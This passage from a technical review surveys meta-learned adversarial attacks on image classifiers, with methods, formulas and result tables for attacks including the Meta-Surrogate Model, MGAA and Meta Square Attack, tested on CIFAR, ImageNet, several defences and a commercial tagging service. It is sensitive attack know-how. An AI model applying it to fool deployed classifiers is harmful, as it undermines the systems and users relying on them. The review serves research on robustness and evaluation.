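| SimBA-DCT | 93.8%, 579 | 96.7%, 108 | 56.4%, 6,597 | 69.9%, 5,951 |
| SignHunter | 99.9%, 106 | 100%, 51 | 99.9%, 1,518 | 99.9%, 1,187 |
| Square Attack | 99.9%, 126 | 100%, 60 | 99.7%, 1,420 | 99.9%, 1,047 |
| Meta Attack | 92.4%, 3,209 | 94.7%, 1,726 | 20.3%, 8,032 | 31.0%, 6,929 |

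Untargeted attacks again gain a lot from the generator. Its first perturbation fooled 71% of images on VGG-16, 60% on ResNet-18, 51% on WRN-50 and 30% on Inception v3, whose architecture differs most from the ResNet-50 surrogate. On Inception v3, the generator raised CG-Attack's average from 251 queries to 271, but it also raised the success rate from 94.1% to 97.0%, so the average now includes harder images. If each failure counts as 10,000 queries, the generator lowers the average from about 830 to about 560.

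In targeted attacks on ImageNet, the generator reduces the number of queries by 1% to 26%, far less than in untargeted attacks. Targeted perturbations generally transfer poorly from one classifier to another, so a generator trained on a single surrogate helps less. The generator still raises the success rate of the weaker attacks, by more than 13 percentage points for SimBA-DCT.

Yin and colleagues also compare the combination of the generator and CG-Attack with TREMBA and AdvFlow. On ImageNet, the combination used fewer queries than either against all four targets, for both goals. The CIFAR-10 comparison is unreliable because its average query counts for TREMBA and AdvFlow match Feng and colleagues' earlier figures to the decimal, even though two of the four target networks are different and Yin and colleagues say they retrained both attacks with their own surrogate.

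The untargeted figures for the paper's own combination also differ from its main CIFAR-10 results. On VGG-19, one table gives 39 queries and the other 263. With the higher figures, the combination uses only 7% to 10% fewer queries than TREMBA on three target models and twice as many on VGG-19, though it still succeeds more often.

### What the generator learns from other images

Yin and colleagues also replaced the flow with a convolutional generator and with a recurrent one, and combined each with Square Attack in the untargeted CIFAR-10 test. Averaged over the four targets, the convolutional generator needed 72 queries, the recurrent one 63 and the flow 44, compared with 249 for Square Attack alone. Square Attack takes only one sample from the generator, so it does not use the probabilities that a flow can compute. The flow's advantage here must come from better samples or from the pre-training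 that its likelihood makes possible.

One test compares the generator with ordinary transfer attacks to isolate transfer between images. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes a perturbation for the image on the surrogate and sends it to the target once, with no further queries, so any success comes from transfer between models. The generator, by contrast, has learned from many other images, and in this test it was not fine-tuned on the surrogate and did not use any target outputs. Each pair of rows below uses the same transfer attack, first on its own and then to produce the generator's pre-training data.

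| Success rate on ImageNet | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | WRN-50 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent (PGD) | 35.5% | 29.6% | 36.6% | 15.7% |
| Generator pre-trained on PGD | 56.8% | 70.0% | 49.5% | 26.4% |
| DI, which also resizes the image at random | 44.2% | 42.0% | 43.3% | 20.1% |
| Generator pre-trained on DI | 68.5% | 80.0% | 67.1% | 49.6% |
| TIMI, which smooths the gradient | 56.7% | 63.4% | 62.3% | 42.5% |
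| Generator pre-trained on TIMI | 66.4% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 42.7% |

The generator does much better than PGD and DI, but only about as well as TIMI. Yin and colleagues attribute the gains to what the generator has learned from many images. This fits with its weaker result when the surrogate and target are the same network, where it succeeds on 74% of images and PGD succeeds on 100%.

But the generator is also limited to low-frequency perturbations on ImageNet, while PGD and DI are not. Low-frequency perturbations are more effective against deep networks in general, as Feng and colleagues note in their supplement to justify the same restriction. TIMI's smoothing also removes high frequencies, and the generator does no better than TIMI on three of the four targets. So some of the apparent transfer between images may be an effect of frequency, and a fairer test would limit PGD and DI to the same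 low frequencies.

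## Surrogates meta-trained to attack without any queries

A generator's first perturbation often works, and when it fails, the attacker can continue with queries. If the target doesn't allow queries, the attacker can only use a transfer attack.

Transfer attacks usually run projected gradient descent (PGD) on the source models. Qin, Xiong and colleagues (2021) argue in *Training Meta-Surrogate Model for Transferable Adversarial Attack* that these models were trained only to classify, so there is no reason to expect attacks on them to transfer well. They use the source models to train a new surrogate, the Meta-Surrogate Model, whose only purpose is to be attacked.

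### A surrogate trained to be attacked

Let $M_\theta$ be the meta-surrogate, $F_1, \dots, F_N$ the source models and $L$ the cross-entropy loss. Write $A(M_\theta, x, y)$ for the adversarial image that a white-box attack on $M_\theta$ makes from image $x$ with correct class $y$. Training looks for

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(F_i(A(M_\theta,x,y)),\,y\big)\right].$$

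At the lower level, the attack changes the image to fool the meta-surrogate. At the upper level, training changes the meta-surrogate's weights so that the attacked image also fools the source models, which stand in for the unseen target.

The objective has no term for classifying images correctly. Only the meta-surrogate's gradient with respect to the pixels matters, because the attack follows that gradient. The meta-surrogate is in effect another perturbation generator, but the attacker gets the perturbation by attacking the model instead of reading its output.

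Training needs the derivative of the adversarial image with respect to $\theta$, but PGD uses only the sign of each gradient component. Like the size and colour of a square in Meta Square Attack, the sign has a derivative of zero almost everywhere. During training, Qin and colleagues replace the sign with a smoother mixture, which they call Customized PGD. If $g$ is the loss gradient at the current image, each step is

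$$\tilde g = \frac{g}{\mathrm{sum}|g|} + \gamma_1\,\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{g}{\mathrm{mean}|g|}\right) + \gamma_2\,\mathrm{sign}(g), \qquad x^{k} = \mathrm{Clip}\Big(x^{k-1}+\frac{\varepsilon_c}{T}\,\tilde g\Big),$$

with $\gamma_1 = \gamma_2 = 0.01$, $T$ steps, and $\varepsilon_c$ setting the step size. The arctangent is a smooth version of the sign. The sign term makes every pixel value move by some minimum amount but passes no derivative.

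Removing the arctangent term lowered success by 17 to 37 percentage points on the CIFAR-10 targets, while removing the sign term lowered it by less than two. On a CIFAR-10 image, the formula's first term averages only 1/3,072, or about 0.0003, per pixel value, compared with 0.01 for the sign term. Without the arctangent, nearly all of the perturbation comes from the sign term, which training cannot learn from, and this probably explains the drop.

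Since $g$ is itself a gradient of the meta-surrogate's loss, differentiating it with respect to the weights requires second derivatives, as in MAML. Training also requires backpropagating through all $T$ steps. Qin and colleagues used seven steps on CIFAR-10 and found that using more tended to reduce success, which they attributed to the difficulty of unrolling so many. On ImageNet, memory limited them to two steps, and they had to train the network in three stages, starting with downsized images. After training, the attacker runs ordinary ten-step PGD on the meta-surrogate.

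### Transfer to unseen targets

For CIFAR-10, the source models were three ResNets, three SeResNets and two MobileNets, and the meta-surrogate was a 13-layer ResNet. The targets were five ordinary models (MobileNet-V3, two ShuffleNets and two SqueezeNets) and three adversarially trained ones. The ℓ∞ bound was 15 on the 0 to 255 scale, almost twice the bound of 8 used in most of the CIFAR-10 tests in earlier sections.

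The table gives success rates averaged over the targets. Momentum PGD attacks the eight source models together and keeps a running average of past gradients. AEG trains a perturbation generator against a classifier that learns to resist it.

| Attack | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary, bound of 8 | Ordinary, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 56% | 65% | not reported | not reported |
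| Momentum PGD | 79% | 91% | 52% | 35% |
| AEG | 90% | 94% | 59% | 44% |
| PGD on the meta-surrogate | 94% | 97% | 68% | 57% |

The meta-surrogate beats AEG by three to four points in the easy tests, nine points under the smaller bound, and 13 points in the targeted attack.

Every attack in the table fooled the adversarially trained targets more often than the ordinary ones. The adversarially trained targets had the same architectures as three of the source models, and their training used single-step attacks with a bound of only 3. They are therefore a weak test of the method against defences.

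The ImageNet targets were a harder test, and three of them had undergone ensemble adversarial training, which trains a classifier on adversarial images made with other models. Each cell below gives the average success rate on ordinary targets, then on these three. The middle column shows the best result among the other hand-designed transfer attacks in each group.

| Source models | Momentum PGD | Best other baseline | PGD on the meta-surrogate |
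|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 34.5%, 7.5% | 62.8%, 24.0% | 84.1%, 44.4% |
| Inception v4 | 43.9%, 9.7% | 67.8%, 32.4% | 81.7%, 43.0% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 45.7%, 13.1% | 70.9%, 39.0% | 48.1%, 20.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 44.8%, 11.2% | 73.0%, 40.7% | 70.3%, 56.2% |
| ResNet-50, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-161 | 83.0%, 57.8% | 87.9%, 66.4% | 92.5%, 78.1% |

The method gains most against the defended targets, and it works even with a single source model. It also combines with other transfer attacks. Replacing plain PGD on the meta-surrogate with IR-PGD, which penalises interactions between pixels, raised the figures in the Inception v3 row to 91% and 60%.

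Inception-ResNet v2 is the exception among the source models. Qin and colleagues say their method is sometimes "slightly worse" there than one of the baselines, but it trailed that baseline by 20 points on Inception v3. They suspected that a small ResNet was a poor match for this source model and retrained with a simplified Inception network, which raised the averages to 64.0% and 37.7%, still below the best baseline. The meta-surrogate's architecture therefore matters a good deal, and an attacker without queries can only test it on models they already own.

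### Rehearsing a black-box step during the attack

Meta Gradient Adversarial Attack (MGAA), from Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Meta Gradient Adversarial Attack*, trains no new network. It changes how the attacker uses a pool of ten existing models to perturb an image. Each of its iterations has four steps:

1. Draw six models at random from the pool.
2. Attack five of them together for $K$ steps, averaging their logits. This imitates a white-box attack and moves the image from $x_i$ to $x_{i,K}$.
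3. Take one step along the gradient of the sixth model, from $x_{i,K}$ to $x_{i,mt}$. The sixth model had no influence on step 2, so it stands in for an unseen target.
4. Discard the movement from step 2 and keep only the last step: $x_{i+1} = x_i + (x_{i,mt} - x_{i,K})$.

The white-box steps only determine where the attack measures the sixth model's gradient. Let $\bar J$ be the loss of the five-model ensemble and $J_6$ the loss of the sixth model. If the white-box attack takes one plain gradient step of size α, then to first order

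$$J_6\big(x+\alpha\nabla\bar J(x)\big) \approx J_6(x) + \alpha\,\nabla\bar J(x)\cdot\nabla J_6(x).$$

The attack raises the loss on the sixth model and favors images where that model's gradient agrees with the ensemble's. Nichol and colleagues found the same kind of agreement term in MAML and Reptile, where the gradients come from different batches of one task instead of different models. MGAA does not differentiate through the white-box steps, so it follows only part of this objective's gradient, as first-order MAML does.

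Even so, Yuan and colleagues say MGAA is not a meta-learning framework and is "only inspired by its philosophy". In the Meta-Surrogate Model, the attacker adjusts a network's weights and can reuse them on every image, whereas MGAA adjusts only the image and carries nothing over to the next one.

MGAA was tested on ImageNet with a perturbation bound of 16 on the 0 to 255 scale. The untargeted attack had six held-out targets, two ordinary networks and four defended ones, and the targeted results cover five of the six. MGAA wraps around an existing attack, so the table compares each base attack run on the whole surrogate pool with the same attack inside MGAA. The untargeted columns also give the time per image.

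| Base attack | Untargeted, alone, 40 iterations | With MGAA, 10 iterations | With MGAA, 40 iterations | Targeted, alone | Targeted, with MGAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 67.2%, 18 s | 69.7%, 23 s | 70.7%, 71 s | 2.8% | 8.6% |
| With random resizing | 85.1%, 22 s | 86.9%, 23 s | 89.1%, 69 s | 19.4% | 47.9% |
| With resizing and gradient smoothing | 92.1%, 19 s | 94.0%, 21 s | 94.7%, 67 s | 23.9% | 38.2% |

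MGAA raises the success rate of an untargeted attack by about two percentage points for roughly the same computing time. The ordinary targets left little room for improvement, since every base attack already fooled them more than 92% of the time. The hardest defended target was a classifier that adds random noise to its input and takes a vote, and MGAA raised success against it from 67.8% to 71.6%. The surrogate pool included three adversarially trained Inception networks, so the attack was already prepared for some of these defences. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation bound of 8, the largest gain was against an adversarially trained ResNet-18, from 46.7% to 68.8%.

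The targeted gains are much larger but harder to interpret. After 40 iterations, the base attack with random resizing succeeded on only 67% of images against the ten pool models themselves, so it had not finished optimising. MGAA raised that to 95%, but with $K = 5$ it computes 26 model gradients per iteration, compared with ten for the base attack. Some of the improvement on unseen targets may come from this extra optimisation, and Yuan and colleagues did not run a targeted comparison at equal computing time. They say they still want to explain the large targeted gain.

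As evidence that the method aligns gradients, the MGAA paper reports a cosine similarity of 0.07 to 0.11 between MGAA's perturbations and the gradients of three unseen targets, compared with −0.07 to −0.10 for the base attack. But the base attack fooled those targets more than 96% of the time, which is odd for perturbations that point against the gradient. The paired values are also nearly equal in size and opposite in sign (0.113 and −0.104, for example), so a difference in sign convention seems possible.

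### Comparison with plain ensembles

Both papers compare their methods with direct attacks on the same source models. The most useful independent comparison is *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), which benchmarks more than a hundred transfer attacks on 1,000 images with an ℓ∞ bound of 16/255. Most of the attacks run on a ResNet-50.

Its headline averages are 47.0% for the Meta-Surrogate Model, 38.3% for momentum on a single ResNet-50, and 66.8% for a plain ensemble of four convolutional networks. The ensemble's average includes the four networks it is built from, which it fools almost every time, so the table leaves those four out and averages over the other nine models.

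| Attack | Four vision transformers | Five defences |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum, one ResNet-50 | 22.8% | 31.5% |
| PGD-style attack on the meta-surrogate | 28.9% | 37.2% |
| CMF, one ResNet-50 | 50.0% | 50.3% |
| Plain ensemble of four networks | 54.4% | 50.4% |
| LLTA, one ResNet-50 | 62.7% | 54.4% |
| DRA, one fine-tuned ResNet-50 | 82.0% | 82.3% |

The plain ensemble beats the meta-surrogate by a wide margin on both groups. The comparison is not quite fair, because the meta-surrogate is a network that came with its own training, and different source models might have produced a better one. Qin and colleagues also never tested it on vision transformers. On the benchmark's adversarially trained model it scored 40.4%, no better than momentum's 40.6%. (The benchmark counts every misclassified image as a success, including any that the model would have got wrong anyway, so even weak attacks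 score about 40% there.)

Two other meta-learning attacks did better. LLTA, from *Learning to Learn Transferable Attack* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2021), creates its tasks from a single surrogate. Each task combines a randomly resized and padded copy of the image with a random change to how the surrogate backpropagates gradients. With one ResNet-50, LLTA transferred better than the four-network ensemble. CMF, which mixes features of different frequencies in its two meta-learning steps, came close to the ensemble. So varying one surrogate can work as well as using several. However, DRA, which fine-tunes the surrogate without a meta-learning loop, scored far higher than both LLTA and CMF.

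Attackers can also simply add more surrogates. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, ran targeted attacks with up to 64 surrogates and found that success rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of their number. The trend also held on defended models, with gains of more than 20 points on adversarially trained ones. Averaging many gradients eventually stalls the attack because they cancel out, so they used an optimiser that encourages the gradients to agree, as MGAA also tries to do. They recommend large ensembles over intricate algorithms for a few surrogates. They did not test a meta-trained surrogate, so one trained on 64 models might still beat an attack on all 64.

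A meta-surrogate also reduces the computation needed to attack each image. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) points out that large ensembles need a gradient from every model at each step. With a meta-surrogate, the attacker uses the source models only during training, then differentiates one small network per image. That paper leaves out methods that modify the surrogate, so it does not test this tradeoff between training computation and computation per image.

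*Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Gao, 2026) keeps the two-level structure but drops the advance training. Its method, BMAT, learns a starting perturbation for each batch of images while briefly adapting the surrogate's weights to resist the attack, then restores the original weights before the next batch. BMAT approximates the upper-level gradient without unrolling the inner steps, which avoids the memory problem that limited Qin and colleagues to two steps on ImageNet. The paper's baselines include several ensemble attacks, but not the Meta-Surrogate Model or MGAA.

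### What a few queries would add

Qin and colleagues also tested Du and colleagues' Meta Attack without queries to the target. It fooled the five ordinary CIFAR-10 targets 38% of the time on average, compared with 56% for plain PGD run on the source models. With queries, Meta Attack had reached 94% on a ResNet18. The tests used different targets and perturbation bounds, but the gap suggests that the predictor depends heavily on the target's outputs.

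Queries matter most where transfer is weak. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, PGD on the meta-surrogate succeeded on only 57% of images. In *Generalizable Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Meta Learning*, Square Attack with the generator and about a hundred queries succeeded on nearly all images with just over half the perturbation bound, though against different targets.

An attacker could use one query to check whether each image fooled the classifier, then run Square Attack on the failures, starting from the meta-surrogate's perturbation. Qin and colleagues did not try this. If 94 images in 100 succeed on the first query and the other six take 1,000 more each, the average is about 61 queries per image, nearly all of them used on the failures.

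Fine-tuning the meta-surrogate on the target's responses to queries would be harder. Ma and colleagues' Simulator learns to reproduce the target's scores, but the meta-surrogate's scores need not resemble those of any classifier. Training them to match the target's could destroy the gradients that make its attacks transfer.

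## How the attackers fare on unseen architectures, datasets and defences

A meta-trained attacker is useful only if it works on classifiers its user does not own. These classifiers can differ from the source models in architecture, classes or training regime, and may also filter images to clean them before classifying them. Published tests cover some of these differences much better than others.

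### How different the targets were

The table lists the source models and main targets of four attacks. The generator comes from *Generalizable Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Meta Learning*.

| Attack and dataset | Source models | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Attack, CIFAR-10 | VGG13, VGG16, GoogLeNet | ResNet18 |
| Meta Attack, TinyImageNet | VGG13, VGG16, ResNet18 | VGG19, ResNet34 |
| Simulator Attack, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | AlexNet, VGG-19, DenseNet-100 and -190, two ResNeXt-29s, PreResNet-110, ResNet-20, -32, -44, -50, -56, -110 and -1202 | PyramidNet-272, GDAS, WRN-28, WRN-40 |
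| Simulator Attack, TinyImageNet | VGG-11, -13, -16 and -19 (two versions of each), ResNet-18, -34, -50, -101 and -152, DenseNet-161, -169 and -201 | DenseNet-121, two ResNeXt-101s |
| Meta Square Attack, CIFAR-10 | One adversarially trained ResNet18 | 16 robust classifiers, mostly wide ResNets |
| Generator, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-110, DenseNet-121, VGG-19, PyramidNet-110 |
| Generator, ImageNet | ResNet-50 | ResNet-18, VGG-16, WRN-50, Inception v3 |

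Many of these targets have architectures similar to those of the source models. A ResNet adds each block's input back to the block's output. PyramidNets, wide ResNets and ResNeXts keep this design but change the number or grouping of channels in their layers. Ten of the Simulator's 14 CIFAR source models and three of its four CIFAR targets are residual networks of this kind. The fourth target, GDAS, is not closely related to any of the source models.

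Having source models with architectures similar to the target's did not clearly help the Simulator Attack. In the ℓ∞ attack on CIFAR-10, Bandits used 1.6 times as many queries as the Simulator Attack on GDAS, and 1.3 times as many on the three residual networks. On CIFAR-100, the ratio was 1.7 on GDAS and between 1.2 and 2.1 on the residual networks. On TinyImageNet, the ratio for DenseNet-121, which had three DenseNets among its source models, was about the same as for the two ResNeXts. GDAS may be easier to imitate because it is the smallest CIFAR target, with 3 million weights against 26 to 56 million for the others.

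Attacks that depend on a good first guess seem to benefit more from training on models similar to the target. Fu and colleagues' shared starting perturbation saved the fewest queries on GoogLeNet, the only target without a close relative among the training models, and the generator's first perturbation succeeded least often on Inception v3. The Simulator can use the target's outputs to correct a poor start, whereas a perturbation that fails on the first query loses its main advantage.

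The papers on these four attacks list no vision transformers among their targets. Vision transformers process an image as a sequence of patches rather than with convolutional filters, so they differ from the source models far more than a ResNeXt differs from a ResNet. The closest evidence comes from attacks without queries, in which the Meta-Surrogate Model did much worse against vision transformers than a plain ensemble of convolutional networks did.

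Some indirect evidence suggests that Meta Square Attack may work on vision transformers. In the tests of the reinforcement-learning attack RIBA, plain Square Attack needed about as many queries on a vision transformer as on Inception v3. The search that Meta Square Attack's controllers steer therefore works on at least one transformer, though the controllers' learned settings might not suit it.

### How the output limits an attacker's reach

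Where an attacker can use a network depends on its output. The Simulator is the least portable because it outputs one score per class, so the attacker needs a separate one for each set of classes. To move a Simulator from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, the attacker would have to replace its last layer, which in a ResNet-34 has 512 weights per class. The 51,200 new weights would be random at first, and the attacker could fit them only to the 20 warm-up probes, which are all slightly different copies of one image.

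Meta Attack's network takes an image and returns a gradient, neither of which depends on the set of classes. It also accepts images of different sizes, so the only restriction on its input is the number of colour channels.

The controllers of Meta Square Attack are more general still, because their inputs, the number of queries so far and a record of recent successes, don't depend on the images or the classes. The size controller outputs the square's width as a fraction of the image's width, so an output of 0.3 gives a square about 10 pixels wide on a 32-pixel image and 68 pixels wide on a 224-pixel one. This could be a handicap, because hand-tuned Square Attack starts with a square covering 30% of the image on CIFAR-10 but only 5% on ImageNet. If the controller starts with squares that are too large on ImageNet, only a lack of recent successes can lead it to shrink them.

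The generator takes an image and random noise and returns a perturbation, so it also has no fixed set of classes. But the attacker trains it by attacking a surrogate, which does have one. For a targeted attack, the surrogate's classes must include the one the attacker wants. The adaptation step has a similar problem, because it compares the surrogate's class probabilities with the target model's.

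The controllers are more general, but they never receive the image, so they cannot make a good first guess for it. The generator often succeeds with one query.

### Gradient prediction on another dataset

Du and colleagues tested whether a meta attacker trained on one dataset works on another. They ran the CIFAR-10 attacker against the TinyImageNet targets and the TinyImageNet attacker against the CIFAR-10 target. Each cell gives the success rate, average ℓ2 change and average number of queries.

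| Target and goal | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 ResNet18, untargeted | 94%, 0.34, 1,583 | 92%, 0.35, 1,765 |
| TinyImageNet VGG19, untargeted | 99%, 0.53, 3,278 | 99%, 0.56, 3,624 |
| TinyImageNet ResNet34, untargeted | 99%, 0.53, 3,268 | 99%, 0.56, 3,540 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet18, targeted | 93%, 0.77, 3,667 | 92%, 0.74, 3,899 |
| TinyImageNet VGG19, targeted | 54%, 1.24, 11,498 | 55%, 1.37, 12,275 |
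| TinyImageNet ResNet34, targeted | 54%, 1.21, 12,897 | 69%, 1.40, 13,435 |

Changing the dataset raised the average number of queries by 4% to 12%. On CIFAR-10 the untargeted attack took 182 more queries, less than a fifth of what one round of measurements uses. In the targeted attack on ResNet34, the network trained on the other dataset had a success rate 15 percentage points higher, but it also changed the images more.

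The CIFAR-10 comparison changes both the training dataset and the source architectures. The network trained on TinyImageNet had learned from a ResNet18, the same architecture as the target, while the network trained on CIFAR-10 had learned only from VGGs and GoogLeNet. This may have hidden part of the drop in performance caused by changing datasets. In the opposite direction, the TinyImageNet network also had an advantage when attacking ResNet34, because its source models included a ResNet18. But the gap there was 8%, smaller than the 11% on VGG19, for which both networks had learned from the same two VGG designs. So the architecture does not seem to account for much of the difference.

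Both datasets consist of small colour photographs, so the change in subject matter is mild. The small penalty could mean that the network learned something general about gradients, or that fine-tuning on the target accounts for most of the attack's performance regardless of what the network learned beforehand. This test cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

### Learned controllers on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

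Yatsura and colleagues trained their controllers on one CIFAR-10 model, then used them on other datasets without retraining. They first attacked robust classifiers, two for CIFAR-100 with an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255 and two for ImageNet with a bound of 4/255. The table shows how much more Meta Square Attack lowered robust accuracy, in percentage points, than the better of the two hand-made schedules did.

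| Robust target | 500 queries | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, Wu et al. | 3.5 | 2.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-100, Cui et al. | 4.9 | 4.5 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| ImageNet ResNet18, Salman et al. | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| ImageNet ResNet50, Engstrom et al. | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

The CIFAR-100 results closely resemble those on CIFAR-10, where the average gain fell from 4.3 points at 500 queries to 0.4 at 5,000. On ImageNet the gain starts smaller but hardly shrinks. One likely reason is that 5,000 queries are few for such large images. After 5,000 queries on ImageNet, the attack still leaves robust accuracy 13 to 18 points above the published figures from stronger attacks, compared with about six points for the better hand-made schedule on CIFAR-10.

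The ImageNet gains are less certain than the CIFAR ones. The standard errors over three runs are about 1 to 1.5 points, roughly ten times those on CIFAR, and most of the gains are only one to two standard errors. If the three runs used different images, which would explain the large errors, the comparison within each run could be more reliable than it looks from the standard errors.

The second ImageNet test used undefended classifiers and a perturbation bound of 0.05. Each cell gives robust accuracy under Square Attack with its original schedule, then under Meta Square Attack. In the targeted rows, an image counts as robust unless the attack makes the classifier predict the chosen class.

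| Target and goal | 500 queries | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, untargeted | 8.8, 2.9 | 5.1, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.0 | 0.0, 0.0 |
| VGG-16, untargeted | 2.8, 1.8 | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.0, 0.0 | 0.0, 0.0 |
| Inception v3, untargeted | 16.6, 10.2 | 6.1, 5.1 | 2.3, 2.6 | 1.0, 1.3 |
| ResNet-50, targeted | 76.9, 67.1 | 75.1, 52.0 | 62.5, 27.8 | 34.4, 12.1 |
| VGG-16, targeted | 74.5, 62.5 | 72.2, 45.2 | 51.5, 16.5 | 17.4, 3.5 |
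| Inception v3, targeted | 77.5, 74.4 | 76.4, 70.6 | 70.9, 60.1 | 59.8, 49.5 |

Meta Square Attack falls behind only on Inception v3, in the untargeted attacks with 2,500 and 5,000 queries. The gap is 0.3 points, or three images in a thousand, and the table has no error estimates. This result is consistent with those on CIFAR-10, where the learned square sizes also fell slightly behind in attacks much longer than those used in training. In the targeted attacks on Inception v3, Meta Square Attack leads by about ten points at both budgets.

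The targeted gains reach 35 points, which is surprising because the controllers trained only on untargeted attacks. But the baseline is probably too weak. Yatsura and colleagues left out AutoAttack's schedule, which had beaten the original schedule at every budget on the robust ImageNet classifiers, by more than five points at 500 queries. Some of the gain could come from comparing the controllers with a poor hand-made schedule.

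Changing the norm hurt the controllers more than changing the dataset. Square Attack's updates are designed differently under ℓ2 than under ℓ∞, and Yatsura and colleagues used the size controller from the ℓ∞ attack in the ℓ2 attack without retraining it. With uniform colours, its average result over five CIFAR-10 models was 0.2 points better than that of AutoAttack's schedule at 500 queries, but 0.3 to 0.4 points worse at larger budgets. When both used learned colours, a controller trained on ℓ2 attacks did about one point better than the transferred one at 2,500 queries. The controllers don't use the image, but they still depend on how the attack turns a square size into a change to the image.

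### Generators on new classes and a commercial service

Yin and colleagues trained their surrogate and generator on CIFAR-10 and attacked classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, which shares no classes with CIFAR-10. The classifiers were a ResNet-18, a VGG-16, a WRN-50 and an Inception v3, and all the attacks were untargeted. They also attacked Imagga, a commercial service that returns a list of labels with confidence scores and covers more than 3,000 kinds of everyday object. The attack had up to 500 queries per image to remove the three highest-ranked labels from each of 100 ImageNet photographs.

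Each cell gives the success rate and the average number of queries per success. The CIFAR-100 figures are averages over the four targets.

| Base attack | CIFAR-100, alone | CIFAR-100, with generator | Imagga, alone | Imagga, with generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 91%, 2,005 | 94%, 886 | 44%, 35 | 67%, 9 |
| CG-Attack | 99%, 284 | 99%, 185 | 74%, 34 | 81%, 21 |
| SimBA-DCT | 98%, 261 | 98%, 169 | 45%, 94 | 57%, 46 |
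| SignHunter | 100%, 119 | 100%, 89 | 51%, 45 | 82%, 20 |
| Square Attack | 100%, 154 | 100%, 75 | 49%, 51 | 69%, 14 |
| Meta Attack | 100%, 561 | 100%, 305 | 16%, 230 | 61%, 101 |

On CIFAR-100, the generator cut queries by a factor of 1.3 to 2.3, compared with 1.7 to 5.7 when the target had the same classes as the surrogate. For Square Attack, the factor fell from 5.7 to 2.1. Poor transfer explains at most part of this drop, because Square Attack alone needs fewer queries on the CIFAR-100 models, which leaves fewer to save. The generator's first perturbation still fooled each target on more than half of the images where the attack succeeded.

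The surrogate in this test had ten classes and the targets had 100. In describing the test, Yin and colleagues do not explain how they matched the two, so it is unclear how the adaptation step worked.

Imagga is a more realistic test because the attacker knows neither the architecture nor the training data. The generator raised the success rate of every base attack by 7 to 45 percentage points. With 100 images, CG-Attack's gain of 7 points could be chance, but SignHunter's gain of 31 points is very unlikely to be. If each failure counts as 500 queries, SignHunter averages about 270 queries per image without the generator and about 110 with it.

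However, the photographs came from ImageNet, as did the surrogate's training data. The test therefore shows that attacks can transfer to an unknown model on familiar kinds of image, but it gives little evidence of how they would fare on images unlike any in the surrogate's training set.

### Input-cleaning defences and the averages that mislead

Ma and colleagues tested the Simulator Attack on adversarial training and on three other defences, all built on a ResNet-50:

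- ComDefend and Feature Distillation process each image before it reaches the classifier, to remove the adversarial perturbation.
- Prototype conformity loss (PCL) changes the classifier's training so that the internal features of different classes lie far apart. In this test it did not include adversarial training.

The Simulator was retrained without data from the ResNets, so that the target's architecture would be new to it. On TinyImageNet, this left only VGGs and DenseNets to train on.

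The table covers the untargeted attacks under the ℓ∞ bound. The first three result columns give the success rate and the reported average number of queries. The last column gives the average number of queries per image for Bandits, then for the Simulator Attack, with each failure counted as the full 10,000 queries.

| Defence and dataset | NES | Bandits | Simulator Attack | Average with failures: Bandits, Simulator |
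|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComDefend, CIFAR-10 | 60.4%, 1,130 | 44.7%, 786 | 54.9%, 433 | 5,880, 4,750 |
| ComDefend, CIFAR-100 | 78.1%, 892 | 54.1%, 786 | 72.9%, 330 | 5,020, 2,950 |
| ComDefend, TinyImageNet | 69.5%, 1,775 | 39.6%, 893 | 43.0%, 377 | 6,390, 5,860 |
| Feature Distillation, CIFAR-10 | 54.5%, 1,474 | 55.2%, 832 | 60.8%, 391 | 4,940, 4,160 |
| Feature Distillation, CIFAR-100 | 77.6%, 1,071 | 72.5%, 584 | 80.7%, 250 | 3,170, 2,130 |
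| Feature Distillation, TinyImageNet | 33.3%, 2,908 | 12.5%, 1,272 | 21.3%, 746 | 8,910, 8,030 |
| PCL, CIFAR-10 | 65.0%, 728 | 84.0%, 776 | 78.2%, 641 | 2,250, 2,680 |
| PCL, CIFAR-100 | 87.9%, 429 | 97.0%, 321 | 93.1%, 233 | 610, 910 |
| PCL, TinyImageNet | 73.1%, 863 | 95.8%, 909 | 84.2%, 586 | 1,290, 2,070 |
| Adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 16.8%, 858 | 34.8%, 1,941 | 32.3%, 1,529 | 7,200, 7,260 |
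| Adversarial training, CIFAR-100 | 23.1%, 865 | 44.9%, 1,609 | 35.6%, 1,318 | 6,230, 6,910 |
| Adversarial training, TinyImageNet | 23.7%, 945 | 49.0%, 1,855 | 42.5%, 1,631 | 6,010, 6,440 |

As in the tests on undefended models, the reported averages cover only successful attacks. In the supplement, Ma and colleagues define the averages in their graphs the same way.

This selection effect makes attacks that fail on the hard images look better. NES has the lowest average of the three attacks on all three adversarially trained models, but it also has the lowest success rate and mostly succeeds on images that were easy to flip.

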